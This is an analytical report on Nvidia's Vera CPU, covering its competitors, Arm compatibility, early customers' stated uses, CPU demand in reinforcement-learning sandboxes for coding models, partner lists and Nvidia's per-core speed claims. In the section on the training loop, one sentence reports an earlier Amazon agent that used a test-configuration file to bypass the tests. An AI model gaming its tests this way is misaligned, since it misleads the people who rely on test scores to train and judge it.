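AMD's argument is strongest for many independent tasks that aren't urgent. AMD compared a rack of Venice chips with 49,152 cores to a Vera rack with 22,528. At their highest power settings, a 256-core Venice uses 600 watts and a Vera uses 450, or 2.3 watts per core for Venice and 5.1 for Vera. A Vera core would therefore need to do about 2.2 times as much work as a Venice core to be equally efficient. At Vera's lowest setting of 250 watts, it would need to do only about 1.2 times as much, though it would presumably also run more slowly. These figures exclude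 memory, where Vera should use less power.

In July, ServeTheHome similarly expected Vera to compete strongly on single-threaded work, but judged that its 88 cores were too few to win on total throughput, even against some chips already on sale.

Intel is also selling many-core chips for agents. Burke (2026), in *Intel Xeon 6+ Targets Agentic AI Density With 288 E-Cores*, described Intel's new 288-core processor as part of a strategy for agent infrastructure. The chip uses a smaller, more efficient type of core. HotHardware's *Intel Unveils 18A-Built Xeon 6+ Data Center CPUs* described it as excellent for work spread over many cores, but advised buyers who need single-threaded speed to consider waiting for Diamond Rapids, due in 2027. Intel (2026) says Diamond Rapids will have up to 256 cores.

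Nvidia replies that a core is only useful if it has enough data to work on. When every core is busy, the cores compete for memory, cache and power, so Nvidia prefers to compare the speed of each core on a fully loaded chip. The bandwidth figures support this for programs that use a lot of memory, since each core in a 256-core Venice has less than half the bandwidth of a Vera core. The argument is much weaker for programs that mostly use their caches.

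AMD can also compete with Vera using similar chips. StorageReview's *AMD 6th Gen EPYC Venice* reported that AMD repeatedly described Venice as a portfolio, arguing that one kind of CPU does not suit every job. The range includes a 96-core version that runs at up to 5 GHz. In the second half of 2027, AMD plans to release Verano, a host CPU with up to 72 cores and LPDDR5X memory on the same type of removable module as Vera's. Verano's design suggests that AMD agrees with Nvidia about how to design host CPUs, and Nvidia may soon have a competitor for this kind of chip.

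### Software built for x86

Vera also uses the Arm instruction set, so programs compiled for x86 will not run on it directly. Developers have to recompile them for Arm or run them in an emulator, which is usually slower. Python scripts can often run unchanged, but many depend on libraries that contain compiled code. The problem is harder to avoid in sandboxes, where an agent may have to run a customer's existing software, including parts for which the customer has no source code.

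Nvidia says Vera is fully compatible with version 9.2 of the Arm instruction set and can use existing Arm operating systems, libraries and containers (packages that hold a program and the files it needs). Much of this software already runs on other Arm server chips, such as Amazon's Graviton and Nvidia's own Grace. Nvidia says it has shipped nearly 2.5 million Grace CPUs. An AI developer that builds its own harness and sandboxes can prepare Arm versions once and use them on thousands of machines.

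Ordinary businesses may be slower to adopt Vera. In *Nvidia Puts Enterprise Pressure On Intel, AMD With Vera RTX Pro Servers* (Martin, 2026), C.R. Howdyshell, chief executive of Advizex, which installs Nvidia systems, said many customers were new to Arm and comfortable with x86. Howdyshell said they set technical standards and keep to them until an alternative is proven. Nvidia is adding Vera as an option in its RTX Pro range, which already includes servers with x86 CPUs, so these customers do not have to switch.

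## What did early users say they would use Vera for?

By the end of May 2026, Oracle was the only one of the four recipients that had itself said it would deploy Vera. Nvidia described Anthropic and SpaceXAI as evaluating the chip and did not say what OpenAI would use it for. The coding-software company Cursor and the New York Stock Exchange (NYSE), which were not on Buck's tour, also said they would use Vera.

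| Company | Stated use | Most specific statement | Who made it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | CPU-intensive agent work | Evaluating adding Vera | Nvidia |
| OpenAI | None | Exploring Vera | Nvidia |
| SpaceXAI | Reinforcement learning and simulation | Evaluating Vera | Nvidia |
| Oracle | Reasoning and data processing for cloud customers | Plans to deploy hundreds of thousands from 2026 | Oracle |
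| Cursor | Coding agents | "Excited to use" Vera | Cursor |
| NYSE | Message processing | Will expand capacity using Vera | NYSE |

Nvidia's wording varied even within its press release of 31 May. The summary listed Anthropic, OpenAI and SpaceXAI as "planning to adopt" Vera, but the main text said they were "exploring" it. "Exploring" is the safer description, because a company that is exploring a chip may still reject it. Huang named the labs as early users at Computex the next day, but The Next Web pointed out that Nvidia did not say how many units any of them had committed to.

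### Anthropic

According to Nvidia's release, Anthropic was "evaluating adding Vera to scale CPU-intensive agentic workloads". The word "adding" suggests Vera would work alongside the CPUs Anthropic already used. These workloads could include Claude Code's cloud sessions, the sandboxes Anthropic needs for training, or both.

Anthropic's James Bradbury was vaguer, calling Vera "a promising part of the ecosystem when solving for agentic workloads". His comment included no test result, quantity or date. Nvidia used the same quotation in its delivery post and again in the 31 May release, so the repeated quotation is not an update on the evaluation.

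### OpenAI

Neither Nvidia nor Sachin Katti, who accepted the server for OpenAI, said why OpenAI wanted it. The best clue is from March, when Katti commented on a competing chip, the AGI CPU, a data-centre processor that Arm sells under its own name. He said in a statement published by Arm that it would strengthen "the orchestration layer that coordinates large scale AI workloads". Arm also named OpenAI among the customers that would deploy the chip, for uses such as managing accelerators (GPUs and similar processors).

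OpenAI had also been looking for CPUs to run agents. In November 2025, it announced a $38 billion agreement with AWS that gave it the option to expand to "tens of millions of CPUs", though it did not say which ones. Needing that many would give OpenAI good reason to try any promising new CPU, including Vera.

OpenAI had thus said more about Arm's chip than about Nvidia's. It planned a large deployment of Vera Rubin for later in 2026, according to The Next Web. Vera works as a host CPU in that system.

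### Oracle

Karan Batta said that Oracle Cloud Infrastructure planned to deploy hundreds of thousands of Vera CPUs "beginning in 2026". He gave no completion date and didn't say how many of the chips would be hosts for GPUs and how many would be standalone. For example, 200,000 Veras would fill about 5,600 Vera Rubin NVL72 racks and come with 400,000 GPUs if all of them were hosts, but would fill about 780 racks and need no GPUs if all were standalone.

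Batta said Vera suited "high-throughput reasoning workloads". Mahesh Thiagarajan, an executive vice president at Oracle Cloud Infrastructure, also mentioned reasoning in the 31 May release, along with data processing. Reasoning is an odd way to describe a CPU's work, since models do their reasoning on GPUs. The description makes more sense if many of Oracle's Veras were to be hosts for GPUs.

Oracle's customers would decide what to run on most of the chips. Gary Miller said the machine Buck delivered would give customers another system for customising and validating their agents.

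### How a coding model learns from its attempts

SpaceXAI was evaluating Vera for reinforcement learning and "agent-based simulation pipelines", according to Nvidia's delivery post. Nvidia (2026) had announced that SpaceXAI would deploy the chip before the post was rewritten in August, so the description of SpaceXAI as still evaluating it probably dates from May.

Amazon engineers have described in detail how reinforcement learning works for coding models. Yan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Sandman*, report on a service that supplied sandboxes to 122 training runs in two weeks of October 2026. The loop works like this:

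1. The trainer, the program that controls the run, selects a task. Each task has a description of a software problem, a copy of the code and a set of tests.
2. The model, running on GPUs, attempts the task several times. Each attempt has its own sandbox on a CPU server, which executes the model's commands and returns the output.
3. When an attempt ends, the trainer extracts the changes to the code and applies them to a fresh copy in another sandbox. A CPU runs the tests there.
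4. The trainer turns the test results into a score. An attempt that fails the tests gets zero.
5. GPUs adjust the model to make high-scoring attempts more likely. The updated model then starts on more tasks.

Testing in a fresh sandbox makes cheating harder. An earlier agent at Amazon had used a test-configuration file to bypass the tests. But some developers use only one sandbox per attempt. *Rufus-Air* (2026) describes a system that runs each attempt and its tests in the same small virtual machine.

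Amazon calculated its updates with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which compares each attempt with others at the same task. In the standard version, attempt *i* with score *r*ᵢ has an advantage of

*A*ᵢ = (*r*ᵢ − average score) / standard deviation of the scores

Suppose the model makes eight attempts, of which two pass and score 1 while six fail and score 0. The average score is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each successful attempt has an advantage of about +1.73 and each failure about −0.58. The update makes the model more likely to repeat what it did in the successful attempts. If all eight fail, every score equals the average and the model learns nothing from them.

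The trainer needs all eight scores to calculate the average, so one slow test run can hold up seven finished attempts.

### How much CPU capacity the loop needs

Amazon's runs used about 26,000 sandboxes each. In one group of runs, the trainers requested an average of 1.8 sandboxes per second, but the rate reached 132 when two runs started together. Cursor, which trains its own coding models, reports needing hundreds of thousands of sandboxes at once.

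The work is lighter than one might think from these numbers. Yan and colleagues sampled attempts in which sandboxes spent 74 to 91 per cent of their time waiting for the model's next action. In another sample, sandboxes used only 10.5 per cent of the CPU capacity reserved for them. A CPU that was 50 per cent faster would cut a typical sandbox's total time by only 3 to 9 per cent, even if it sped up everything except the wait for the model.

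A server can run out of memory before it runs out of CPU capacity. Amazon usually reserved two processor threads and 8 GiB of memory for each sandbox. One of its server types had enough threads for 46 of these sandboxes but enough memory for only 21. A Vera with the full 1.5 TB would have enough memory for about 170 sandboxes and enough threads for 88. Its operator could fit more than 88 by letting idle sandboxes share threads.

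### Where a slow sandbox delays training

In the simplest form of reinforcement learning, the trainer waits for every attempt in a batch before it updates the model, so even rare delays matter. If each attempt has a 1 per cent chance of getting a slow sandbox, a batch of 512 has a 99.4 per cent chance of getting at least one.

*LEGO-RL* (2026), which describes another training system for coding agents, reports that setting up sandboxes and checking results took little time on average but occasionally much longer. The system therefore sets a separate time limit for each stage and schedules attempts independently, so one bad attempt does not hold up the batch.

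Attempts also differ in length for reasons unrelated to the sandbox. The speaker in a talk on Cursor's training described attempts that could involve hundreds of tool calls and finish at irregular times, according to a summary by AI Engineer, a conference organiser.

Amazon's trainer reduces the problem by updating the model from whichever groups have finished while other attempts continue, but waiting for training data still took 65 to 78 per cent of each update cycle. To find out why, Yan and colleagues traced 3,734 cycles from regular training and controlled experiments, and looked at the attempt that ended each wait.

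Running tests took 8 to 11 per cent of the cycle when each attempt faced one set of tests, and 38 per cent when it faced two. Getting a new sandbox for the tests took another 4.5 to 6.8 per cent. Getting the sandbox for the attempt took at most 0.9 per cent.

Test runs are therefore a promising place for Vera to save time. If they ran 1.5 times as fast, the cycle would shorten by about 3 to 4 per cent with one set of tests and 13 per cent with two. These figures are rough because another attempt might then become the slowest, while faster commands during the attempts could save more time.

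A faster CPU would do less for sandbox start-up. In one set of Amazon's tests, creating a sandbox took a median of 17.4 seconds when the server first had to download the task's software, and 4.1 seconds when it already had a copy. Better storage or planning would address this delay more directly.

In a July post, Nvidia gave a more dramatic example, in which a hypothetical CPU completes only 45 per cent of its evaluations within the training window. It wrote that Vera, with cores 1.8 times as fast, could complete up to 85 per cent. An improvement of that size is possible if many evaluations narrowly miss a fixed deadline. In a system like Amazon's, missing the deadline wastes less work because an attempt that finishes late can still count towards a later update.

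Even a small improvement could be worth paying for. Yan and colleagues estimated that sandboxes cost 1.7 to 4.0 per cent as much as the GPUs, so spending 50 per cent more on them would cost at most an extra 2 per cent of the GPU bill.

### What a simulation pipeline adds

Nvidia did not explain what SpaceXAI's pipelines simulate. The pipelines may be the loop already described, since Nvidia's July post uses "simulations" to mean the stage in which the model generates its attempts. But researchers more often use "agent-based simulation" for a program that models many individuals, such as drivers or traders, who react to one another.

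Suppose a developer wants to train a model to handle airline bookings. Letting it practise on real passengers would be slow and risky. A simulator can instead provide invented passengers, a booking database and cancelled flights. Each time the model acts, the simulator updates the database, works out how the passenger responds and returns the result. A full pipeline also needs programs that invent new situations, score the outcomes and store them for training.

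Running a simulation can be harder work for a CPU than hosting a coding sandbox, which is often idle until the next command arrives. A simulated airport may have to keep running while the model decides what to do. If an attempt lasts 1,000 steps and each step needs 20 milliseconds of calculation, the simulator adds 20 seconds. A core 1.5 times as fast would cut this to about 13 seconds, but extra cores would help only if the simulator could split each step among them.

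Some simulations suit GPUs better, as Huang said in May. One example is a physics simulation that repeats the same arithmetic for thousands of objects. It is hard to say how much SpaceXAI's pipelines would gain from Vera without knowing what they simulate.

### Cursor

When Nvidia launched Vera in March, two months before the deliveries, it wrote that Cursor was "adopting" the chip for its coding agents. Michael Truell, Cursor's chief executive, said the company was excited to use Vera to improve throughput and efficiency and give customers faster, more responsive agents. Truell did not mention a quantity or a date, and Nvidia did not include Cursor in its May list of customers exploring Vera.

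Truell was talking about the product that customers use, but Cursor could use the same chips for training. It adapted its training sandboxes from the cloud system behind its Background Agents, which work on customers' code. Cursor already trains on a mix of x86 and Arm machines, so it should find Vera easier to adopt than a company that has only used x86.

Cursor and SpaceXAI are no longer fully independent examples of interest in Vera. By July, Cursor was about to become a SpaceX subsidiary, according to Peers in *SpaceX Makes AI Advances, With a Little Help From Cursor*.

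### The New York Stock Exchange

The NYSE plans to use Vera to handle its message traffic, which has little to do with AI agents. Lynn Martin, president of NYSE Group, said in Nvidia's 31 May release that the exchange processes more than 1.1 trillion messages a day and, using Vera, "will be scaling our capacity while further optimizing latency", the delay in handling each message. A daily total of 1.1 trillion averages about 13 million messages a second over 24 hours, and the rate is presumably much higher during trading.

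Martin said the exchange was working with Redpanda, whose software passes streams of messages between programs. Redpanda (2025) had announced the previous August that the NYSE used its software to deliver market data to customers through NYSE Cloud Streaming. It said the exchange's traffic was then more than 500 billion messages a day. If the two figures count the same things, traffic more than doubled in under a year, which would explain why the exchange wanted more capacity. Martin did not specify which of the exchange's systems would use Vera.

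Martin sounded more certain than the companies selling the technology. HPE (2026), which makes the server, and Nvidia both wrote that the NYSE was "exploring" the project. That seems more accurate, because HPE did not plan to sell the server until the autumn.

The exact wording of Martin's quotation is weak evidence, because somebody evidently adjusted it to suit the announcement. In the Nvidia and HPE versions, the exchange is collaborating with "Redpanda and HPE", but Redpanda's *Real-time streaming for the agentic era with NVIDIA* leaves HPE out.

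### What a useful trial would measure

SpaceXAI could test whether Vera improves reinforcement learning by training the same model on the same tasks and GPUs, once with Vera and once with its existing CPUs. It could then compare the number of scored attempts per hour and how quickly the model improved. The two sets of CPUs should cost the same or use the same power. Otherwise, a larger number of ordinary cores might have produced the same gain.

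Measuring only one part of the loop can mislead. Yan and colleagues found that keeping test sandboxes ready in advance cut the typical wait for one from 6.2 seconds to 0.12. But over three pairs of training runs, each update cycle after the first was only 8.7 seconds shorter on average. The 95 per cent confidence interval ran from 38.4 seconds shorter to 21 seconds longer, so it is unclear whether training became any faster. Keeping the sandboxes ready also reserved 2.46 times as much CPU time.

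A trial of Vera also needs to keep the sandbox software the same. *The Rollout Infrastructure Tax in Coding-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Graviet, Pešut and colleagues, 2026) compared four kinds of sandbox on identical coding work with comparable resources. Graviet and colleagues work for Daytona, which sells sandboxes. An attempt with 150 actions took 23.4 seconds on the fastest sandbox and 42.5 seconds on the slowest, not counting the model's own time. That 1.8-fold difference is as large as the one Nvidia advertises for Vera's cores, and over a million attempts it would add up to 5,316 hours of machine time. A trial of Vera should report the 95th percentile as well as the median, as Graviet and colleagues did, because the slowest sandboxes cause so many of the delays.

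The same code might also get a different score after a move from x86 to Arm. Yan and colleagues tested 500 known solutions under varying conditions, and 15 of them passed in some conditions but failed in others. Blocking network access accounted for 11 of these. They did not change the processor type, but a library that behaves differently on Arm could distort training in the same way.

For agents that serve customers, Nvidia recommends counting completed user sessions, a sensible measure because it includes the model, the tools and the waiting between them. In a 33-minute Claude Code session that Nvidia examined, the main agent spent most of the time on a long chain of steps, with occasional bursts of parallel work by sub-agents. Testing a single tool call would not capture this mix of sequential and parallel work.

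The AI search company Perplexity tested Vera on part of its real work, copying a code repository and running the tests in sandboxes. Nvidia reported in July that Vera finished about 1.5 times as fast as an x86 system. But Nvidia did not identify the x86 chip, say how many sandboxes were running or report whether users' sessions finished sooner.

The single servers that Buck delivered in May were enough for a test like Perplexity's. With one server, a company could measure how well its existing software ran on Vera and how much each sandbox slowed down when the machine was full. But one server was too small to test what would happen when a training run requested thousands of sandboxes at once. At Amazon, many of the failures and delays in such bursts came from the shared software that approves new sandboxes and assigns their network addresses.

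## Which cloud companies and system makers did Nvidia name as partners?

On Nvidia's earnings call of 20 May 2026, two days after Buck finished his tour of the four companies, chief financial officer Colette Kress said that every major hyperscaler and system maker was partnering with Nvidia to deploy Vera. Huang repeated the claim at the end of the call. Hyperscalers run very large cloud data centres. System makers, such as Dell and Supermicro, build and sell servers around other firms' chips.

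The technology news site The Stack attributed the claim to both executives, but neither listed the partners. Kress made the claim between the $200 billion market estimate and the forecast of nearly $20 billion in CPU revenue, so investors could easily have taken it as support for both.

Nvidia named partners in press releases on 16 March and 31 May. The names largely support the claim about system makers. The claim about hyperscalers is harder to defend, because Nvidia did not list Amazon, Google or Microsoft as a Vera CPU customer in either release. That claim holds only if it counts the Vera CPUs inside Vera Rubin systems.

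### The names in March and May

The table uses Nvidia's own verbs because Nvidia used several, sometimes two for the same company. The last column covers Huang's Computex keynote, which began on the morning of 1 June in Taipei (the evening of 31 May in California).

| Company | 16 March release | 31 May release | Reports of the keynote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI | Not named | Exploring | Early users |
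| Oracle | Collaborating; planning to deploy | Exploring; planning to deploy | Early user, in one report of three |
| ByteDance, CoreWeave, Lambda, Nebius, Nscale | Collaborating; planning to deploy | Exploring; planning to deploy | – |
| Cloudflare, Crusoe, Together AI, Vultr | Planning to deploy | Planning to deploy | – |
| Alibaba | Collaborating; planning to deploy | **Not named** | – |
| Meta | Collaborating | **Not named** | – |
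| Akamai, Starburst | Not named | **Planning to deploy** | – |
| Redpanda | Using | Planning to deploy | – |
| Amazon, Google, Microsoft | Not named | Not named | – |
| Dell, HPE, Lenovo, Supermicro | Collaborating; adopting | Offering | – |
| 14 other system makers, most of them Taiwanese | Adopting | Offering | – |
| Cisco | Adopting | **Not named** | – |

CoreWeave, Crusoe, Lambda, Nebius and Nscale are often called neoclouds, meaning younger companies that mainly rent out GPUs for AI. The 14 other system makers include Foxconn, Quanta, Wistron, ASUS and Gigabyte.

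Between March and May, the list of cloud providers planning to deploy Vera grew from 11 to 13. Alibaba dropped out, while Akamai, Redpanda and Starburst joined. Redpanda and Starburst are best known for data software, so the list grew without gaining another large cloud company. The list of system makers shrank from 19 to 18 when Cisco dropped out. In January, Nvidia had expected Cisco to sell servers based on Rubin, but Cisco is also missing from the list of Vera Rubin manufacturers in Nvidia's (2026) companion release of 31 May.

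Nvidia gave no reason in the May release for omitting Alibaba, Meta or Cisco. ByteDance, which is Chinese like Alibaba, stayed on the list. According to The Next Web, Buck told reporters in July that Nvidia was shipping Vera Rubin systems to Meta, among others, so Meta's absence from the list does not show that it had lost interest.

The March release also listed four scientific computing centres that planned to deploy Vera, including Los Alamos National Laboratory. Nvidia did not mention them in May.

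Reports of the keynote differ slightly on Oracle. The Next Web included it among the early users that Huang named. King's Bloomberg story, *Nvidia says Anthropic, OpenAI among users of new Vera chip*, left it out, as did ServeTheHome's *NVIDIA Computex 2026 Keynote Live Coverage* (2026) in its notes on a slide about early adopters. The difference matters little because Nvidia listed Oracle in the release. The Next Web also expected the other major clouds to offer Vera in the second half of 2026, but did not name them.

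### Who counts as a hyperscaler?

Huang said on the May call that hyperscalers were the easiest customers to sell to "because there are only five or six of them". He did not name them, but they must include Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which run the three largest public clouds. Meta and Oracle are the most likely fourth and fifth. Of these five companies, Nvidia named two as Vera CPU customers in March and only one, Oracle, in May.

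Nvidia used the word "hyperscaler" more loosely in its press releases. In March it counted CoreWeave among the "leading hyperscalers", and in May it added Lambda, Nebius and Nscale. But on the May call, Kress introduced new sales categories, with Hyperscale covering public clouds and the largest consumer internet companies. When Bernstein analyst Stacy Rasgon asked where the neoclouds belonged, Huang confirmed that they were in the other data-centre category, together with businesses, industry and national AI projects.

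Neoclouds are still important customers. The Hyperscale category brought in $38 billion that quarter, and the category that includes neoclouds brought in $37 billion. But of the six companies Nvidia called hyperscalers in the May release, only ByteDance and Oracle clearly fit the definition it had given investors 11 days earlier.

### Counting the Veras inside Vera Rubin racks

The claim about hyperscalers is much better supported if it includes Vera's role as a host CPU. In January, Nvidia (2026) named AWS, Google Cloud, Microsoft and Oracle among the first cloud providers that would rent out Vera Rubin systems in 2026. It also expected Meta to adopt the Rubin platform. These five companies are the likeliest hyperscalers. Wccftech's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin Achieves 40 Million Times More Compute In 10 Years* lists the same four cloud providers.

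Their Vera Rubin systems could contain hundreds of thousands of Veras. Kress said on the May call that Google's A5X service could support up to 960,000 Rubin GPUs across several sites. With one Vera for every two GPUs, a system of that size would need 480,000 Veras. That is a maximum, and Google has not necessarily ordered that many. According to Nvidia's January release, Microsoft's newest AI data centres will scale to hundreds of thousands of Vera Rubin superchips, each of which combines one Vera with two GPUs.

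When an analyst asked how quickly sales of the combined Vera Rubin platform would grow, Kress replied that Nvidia already had purchase orders and "almost all of our major customers ready to go". Three months earlier, Kress had said that Nvidia expected every cloud model builder to deploy Vera Rubin, Tom's Hardware reported.

The four cloud providers specifically planned to adopt Vera Rubin, so their plans include the Vera CPU. Plans to adopt Rubin GPUs do not always include it, because Nvidia intended the smaller HGX Rubin NVL8 for x86 CPUs when it announced the system in January, and added a design with Vera only in March.

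The claim is therefore true, or very nearly true, if host CPUs count. But Kress and Huang seemed to mean standalone CPUs. They made the claim while describing a market that Nvidia had supposedly "never addressed before", which cannot be host CPUs because Nvidia had already sold Grace as one. Huang also told Arya that the $20 billion covered only standalone CPUs. An investor who heard these statements together could reasonably have concluded that Amazon, Google and Microsoft were preparing to deploy standalone Veras.

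Orders for Vera Rubin are also weak evidence that cloud companies want the CPU for its own sake, because every NVL72 rack includes 36 Veras. In the January release, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, attributed Google's interest to customers' demand for Nvidia GPUs and did not mention Vera. Orders for standalone Veras are stronger evidence, because the buyer has to prefer them to other CPUs.

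Amazon, Google and Microsoft design their own CPUs, Graviton, Axion and Cobalt respectively, which all use Arm's instruction set. King listed Graviton, Intel's Xeon and AMD's EPYC as competitors to Vera. A cloud company with its own CPU has less reason to buy Nvidia's, particularly for ordinary work that does not need very fast cores.

This may help explain why the three were missing from the lists, but it cannot be the whole explanation, because Alibaba also designs an Arm server CPU and Nvidia still named it in March. In-house Arm chips also make Vera easier to adopt in one respect, because much of the software in these clouds already runs on Arm.

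"Partnering" could also have referred to private talks. AWS announced in August that it was working with Nvidia to bring Vera-based infrastructure to its cloud, and the two companies may well have been discussing this in May. But AWS did not receive its first Vera server until that August, according to Nvidia's delivery post, so any partnership over standalone Veras was at an early stage when Kress and Huang spoke.

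On 25 August, Tom's Hardware described SpaceXAI as only the second hyperscaler, after Meta, to commit to Vera outside full Vera Rubin racks. That is far short of "every", although the count is debatable. SpaceXAI is better known as an AI developer, and the article may have overlooked standalone chips in Oracle's plans.

### Meta's February agreement

Meta's commitment dates from 17 February, a month before Nvidia launched Vera. Nvidia said that day it had signed a multiyear deal to sell Meta millions of current and future AI chips, according to Reuters' *Nvidia to sell Meta millions of chips in multiyear deal* (2026). It covers Blackwell and Rubin GPUs as well as standalone installations of Grace and Vera CPUs. Nvidia did not disclose the deal's value.

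A signed sale is a stronger commitment than anything in the March and May lists. But the "millions" include both GPUs and CPUs, and the companies did not say how many would be standalone Veras.

In Meta's own announcement (Meta, 2026), chief executive Mark Zuckerberg said the company would use the Vera Rubin platform to build "leading-edge clusters". Meta also said it had adopted Nvidia's Ethernet networking, and Nvidia's security technology for AI features in WhatsApp. The announcement mentions CPUs only in a comment by Huang about designing CPUs, GPUs, networking and software together, and does not mention standalone Vera CPUs.

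Tom's Hardware reported that Meta would run servers with only Grace CPUs in production, and that Vera would follow "as soon as 2027". Any large standalone Vera deployment was therefore at least nine months away when Nvidia named Meta in March as a company collaborating to deploy the chip. Starting with Grace makes technical sense because software that Meta prepares for it should also run on Vera.

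### What system makers do

Nvidia designs the processors and publishes reference designs for the machines around them, but other companies make most of those machines. ServeTheHome noted that Nvidia relies heavily on partners in Taiwan to supply parts, build the systems and ship them. Nvidia counted 150 suppliers and manufacturers for Vera Rubin in Taiwan. Worldwide, the work involved more than 350 factories in 30 countries.

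A system maker builds a standalone server by mounting one or two Vera processors on a motherboard and adding power supplies, storage, network connections and cooling. It adapts the firmware (the built-in software that starts the machine) and tests the result. It then sells the server and handles repairs.

Dell, HPE, Lenovo and Supermicro sell servers under their own names, often to businesses that want one supplier to call when there is a problem. Manufacturers such as Foxconn, Quanta and Wistron build machines in very large numbers, often to a cloud company's specifications or for another brand.

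Nvidia can deal directly with five or six hyperscalers, but it needs system makers to reach everyone else. Huang estimated the rest of the market at about 250,000 companies and said many businesses would rather buy and operate a finished system than build one. A bank that already buys its servers from Dell can order a Vera server through the same sales team and support contract.

How much system makers have to design depends on the product. In February, Tom's Hardware reported a market rumour that Nvidia would ship complete Vera Rubin compute trays, the drawer-like units that slide into a rack, with the processors, cooling and connections already installed. That would leave system makers little to design, though they would still have to assemble and test the racks. Some also add their own technology, such as Lenovo's Neptune liquid cooling, which its chief executive mentioned in Nvidia's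 January release. System makers probably have more freedom with standalone servers, because customers want different sizes, storage and cooling.

The claim that every major system maker was a partner is nearly true. The 18 companies on the May list include the best-known server brands and the main Taiwanese manufacturers. The most obvious omission is Cisco, which Nvidia had named in March.

A long list of system makers is little indication of how many Veras customers will buy. Dell and HPE can add a Vera server to their catalogues while still selling Intel and AMD models, and they can build fewer Vera servers if demand is weak. Several partners may also handle the same chip. For example, Wistron could build a server that Dell sells to CoreWeave, and that one machine would account for all three companies appearing on Nvidia's lists.

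### What "collaborating", "planning to deploy" and "offering" mean

On the May call, Kress described Nvidia's Blackwell GPUs as "adopted and deployed by every major hyperscaler". For Vera, Kress said only that hyperscalers were partnering with Nvidia to deploy it, so deployment may still be some way off.

"Collaborating" is the weakest of the three terms in the lists. Two companies can collaborate by testing software on a sample chip, without either buying or selling anything afterwards. But Nvidia followed its March list of collaborators with the sentence "This broad adoption establishes Vera as the new CPU standard". System makers were not due to start selling the chip until the second half of the year, so it could not yet have been broadly adopted.

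"Planning to deploy" Vera is more definite than "exploring" it, but Nvidia gave no quantities or dates for most of the cloud providers it described this way, and a company can drop a plan without breaking a contract. Nvidia also used the phrase inconsistently. In the May release, it described Oracle, ByteDance and four neoclouds as "exploring" Vera in one paragraph and "planning to deploy" it in another. In the March release, it wrote that Redpanda "is using Vera", but in May it listed Redpanda among the companies planning to deploy it.

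"Offering" applies to system makers and should mean that customers can order a server. The word was premature in May, because Nvidia wrote in the same release that Dell, HPE, Lenovo and Supermicro "will be offering" standalone Vera servers. A system maker that offers a server has paid to develop it but has not promised to sell any particular number.

Nvidia classed its expectations about partners as forward-looking statements, which are "not guarantees of future performance", in the notes at the end of each release. This is a good reason not to read the lists of partners as orders, though it doesn't cast doubt on the sincerity of the plans, since American companies routinely include such notices.

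The Texas Advanced Computing Center had tested Vera on six scientific applications by March and expected to offer it to users of Horizon, its new supercomputer, later in 2026. Oracle was the only listed cloud company to give a quantity, with a plan for hundreds of thousands of chips.

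## How well supported are Nvidia's speed claims?

Nvidia's best-known claim for Vera, that it is 1.8 times as fast as x86 CPUs, compares single cores on fully loaded chips. Nvidia's measurements support it for some kinds of program, and outside tests make it plausible. Whole chips are much closer in speed. In results that Nvidia published in July 2026, a server with two Veras did only 3 per cent more work than one with two of AMD's 128-core EPYC 9755s. There is much less evidence for Nvidia's claims about efficiency and rack density.

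### What each claim compares

| Date (2026) | Claim | Compared with | Measured per |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 March | 50 per cent faster | AMD Turin and Intel Granite Rapids | Core, apparently |
| 16 March | Twice as efficient | x86 server racks | Watt |
| 20 May | Up to 1.5x the performance | x86 | Core |
| 20 May | 2x the performance | x86 | Watt |
| 20 May | 4x the density | x86 | Rack |
| 31 May | 1.8x faster task completion | x86 | Not stated |
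| July | Up to 1.8x on agent-related tests | AMD EPYC 9755 | Core |

In its March press release, Nvidia compared Vera with "traditional rack-scale CPUs", a term that could cover many chips. The names in the table come from a footnote to a technical post, in which Nvidia also changed "50 per cent faster" to "up to" 1.5x, for sandbox work with every core busy. The footnote gives only the chip families, Turin and Granite Rapids, and not the models Nvidia tested. The Turin family alone ranges from fast 64-core models to slower 192-core ones.

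Colette Kress added the words "per core" to Nvidia's speed claim on the company's May earnings call. Eleven days later, in a release on 31 May, Nvidia raised the figure to 1.8x, although the chip was already in full production. The release gave no reason for the increase and named no rival chip. A footnote in a later Nvidia technical post identifies the rival only as "the latest x86 CPU".

Nvidia is also inconsistent about whether 1.8x is a minimum or a maximum. It claims "more than 1.8x" in that post but "up to 1.8x" on its product page, which limits the claim to compiling code, running Python tools and analysing software.

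### How a 3 per cent lead becomes 80 per cent

Nvidia first named a rival in July, in a white paper with results from SPEC CPU 2026, an industry-standard set of test programs. It ran the "rate" version of the integer tests, which include compilers, the Python interpreter and a database. This version runs a copy of each program on every thread and measures how much work the whole machine completes.

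The two-Vera server scored 925 and the two-EPYC server 898, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia deep dives Vera CPU for AI data centers*. Nvidia's charts nevertheless showed leads of 70 or 80 per cent on some tests, because it had divided each score by the number of cores:

- Vera: 925 / 176 cores = 5.26 per core
- EPYC 9755: 898 / 256 cores = 3.51 per core

Vera's overall lead per core, averaged over all 14 tests, is therefore 1.50x, the figure Nvidia advertised in March. The 1.8x figure applies to a group of tests that Nvidia considers typical of agents. Futurum Group's *NVIDIA Aims Vera Rubin at Agentic Post-Training With Proven CoreWeave Results* gives 1.8x for agentic work and 1.6x for chip-design software, so Vera's lead on some of the other tests must be below 1.5x.

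An EPYC 9755 has 128 cores and Vera has 88, so a Vera core has to be 1.45 times as fast for the two chips to perform equally. A 1.8x lead per core is therefore a lead of about 1.24x per chip.

"Faster task completion" is still a fair description of the result. Suppose every thread on both servers runs a copy of the same test, and each copy takes 90 seconds on the EPYCs and 50 on the Veras. Each copy finishes 1.8 times as fast on Vera. But the EPYC server runs 512 copies at once and the Vera server runs 352, so the Vera server completes only 1.24 times as many per minute. A programmer waiting for one agent would care about the first ratio, while a company with a fixed number of servers and a long queue of jobs would care more about the second.

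Nvidia made much the same argument when Tom's Hardware asked about the charts. Comparing cores on a busy chip is reasonable, but the charts would have been clearer with the whole-chip scores beside the per-core ones. Nvidia showed them together only at the end of the white paper, according to ServeTheHome.

The detailed results are also hard to check. Nvidia published Vera's score on each of the 14 tests but only the overall score for the EPYC, and Tom's Hardware could not work out the EPYC's individual scores. Nvidia did run the tests, but SPEC classes the results as estimates because the reference system Nvidia used was not yet on general sale.

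### The choice of rival and compiler

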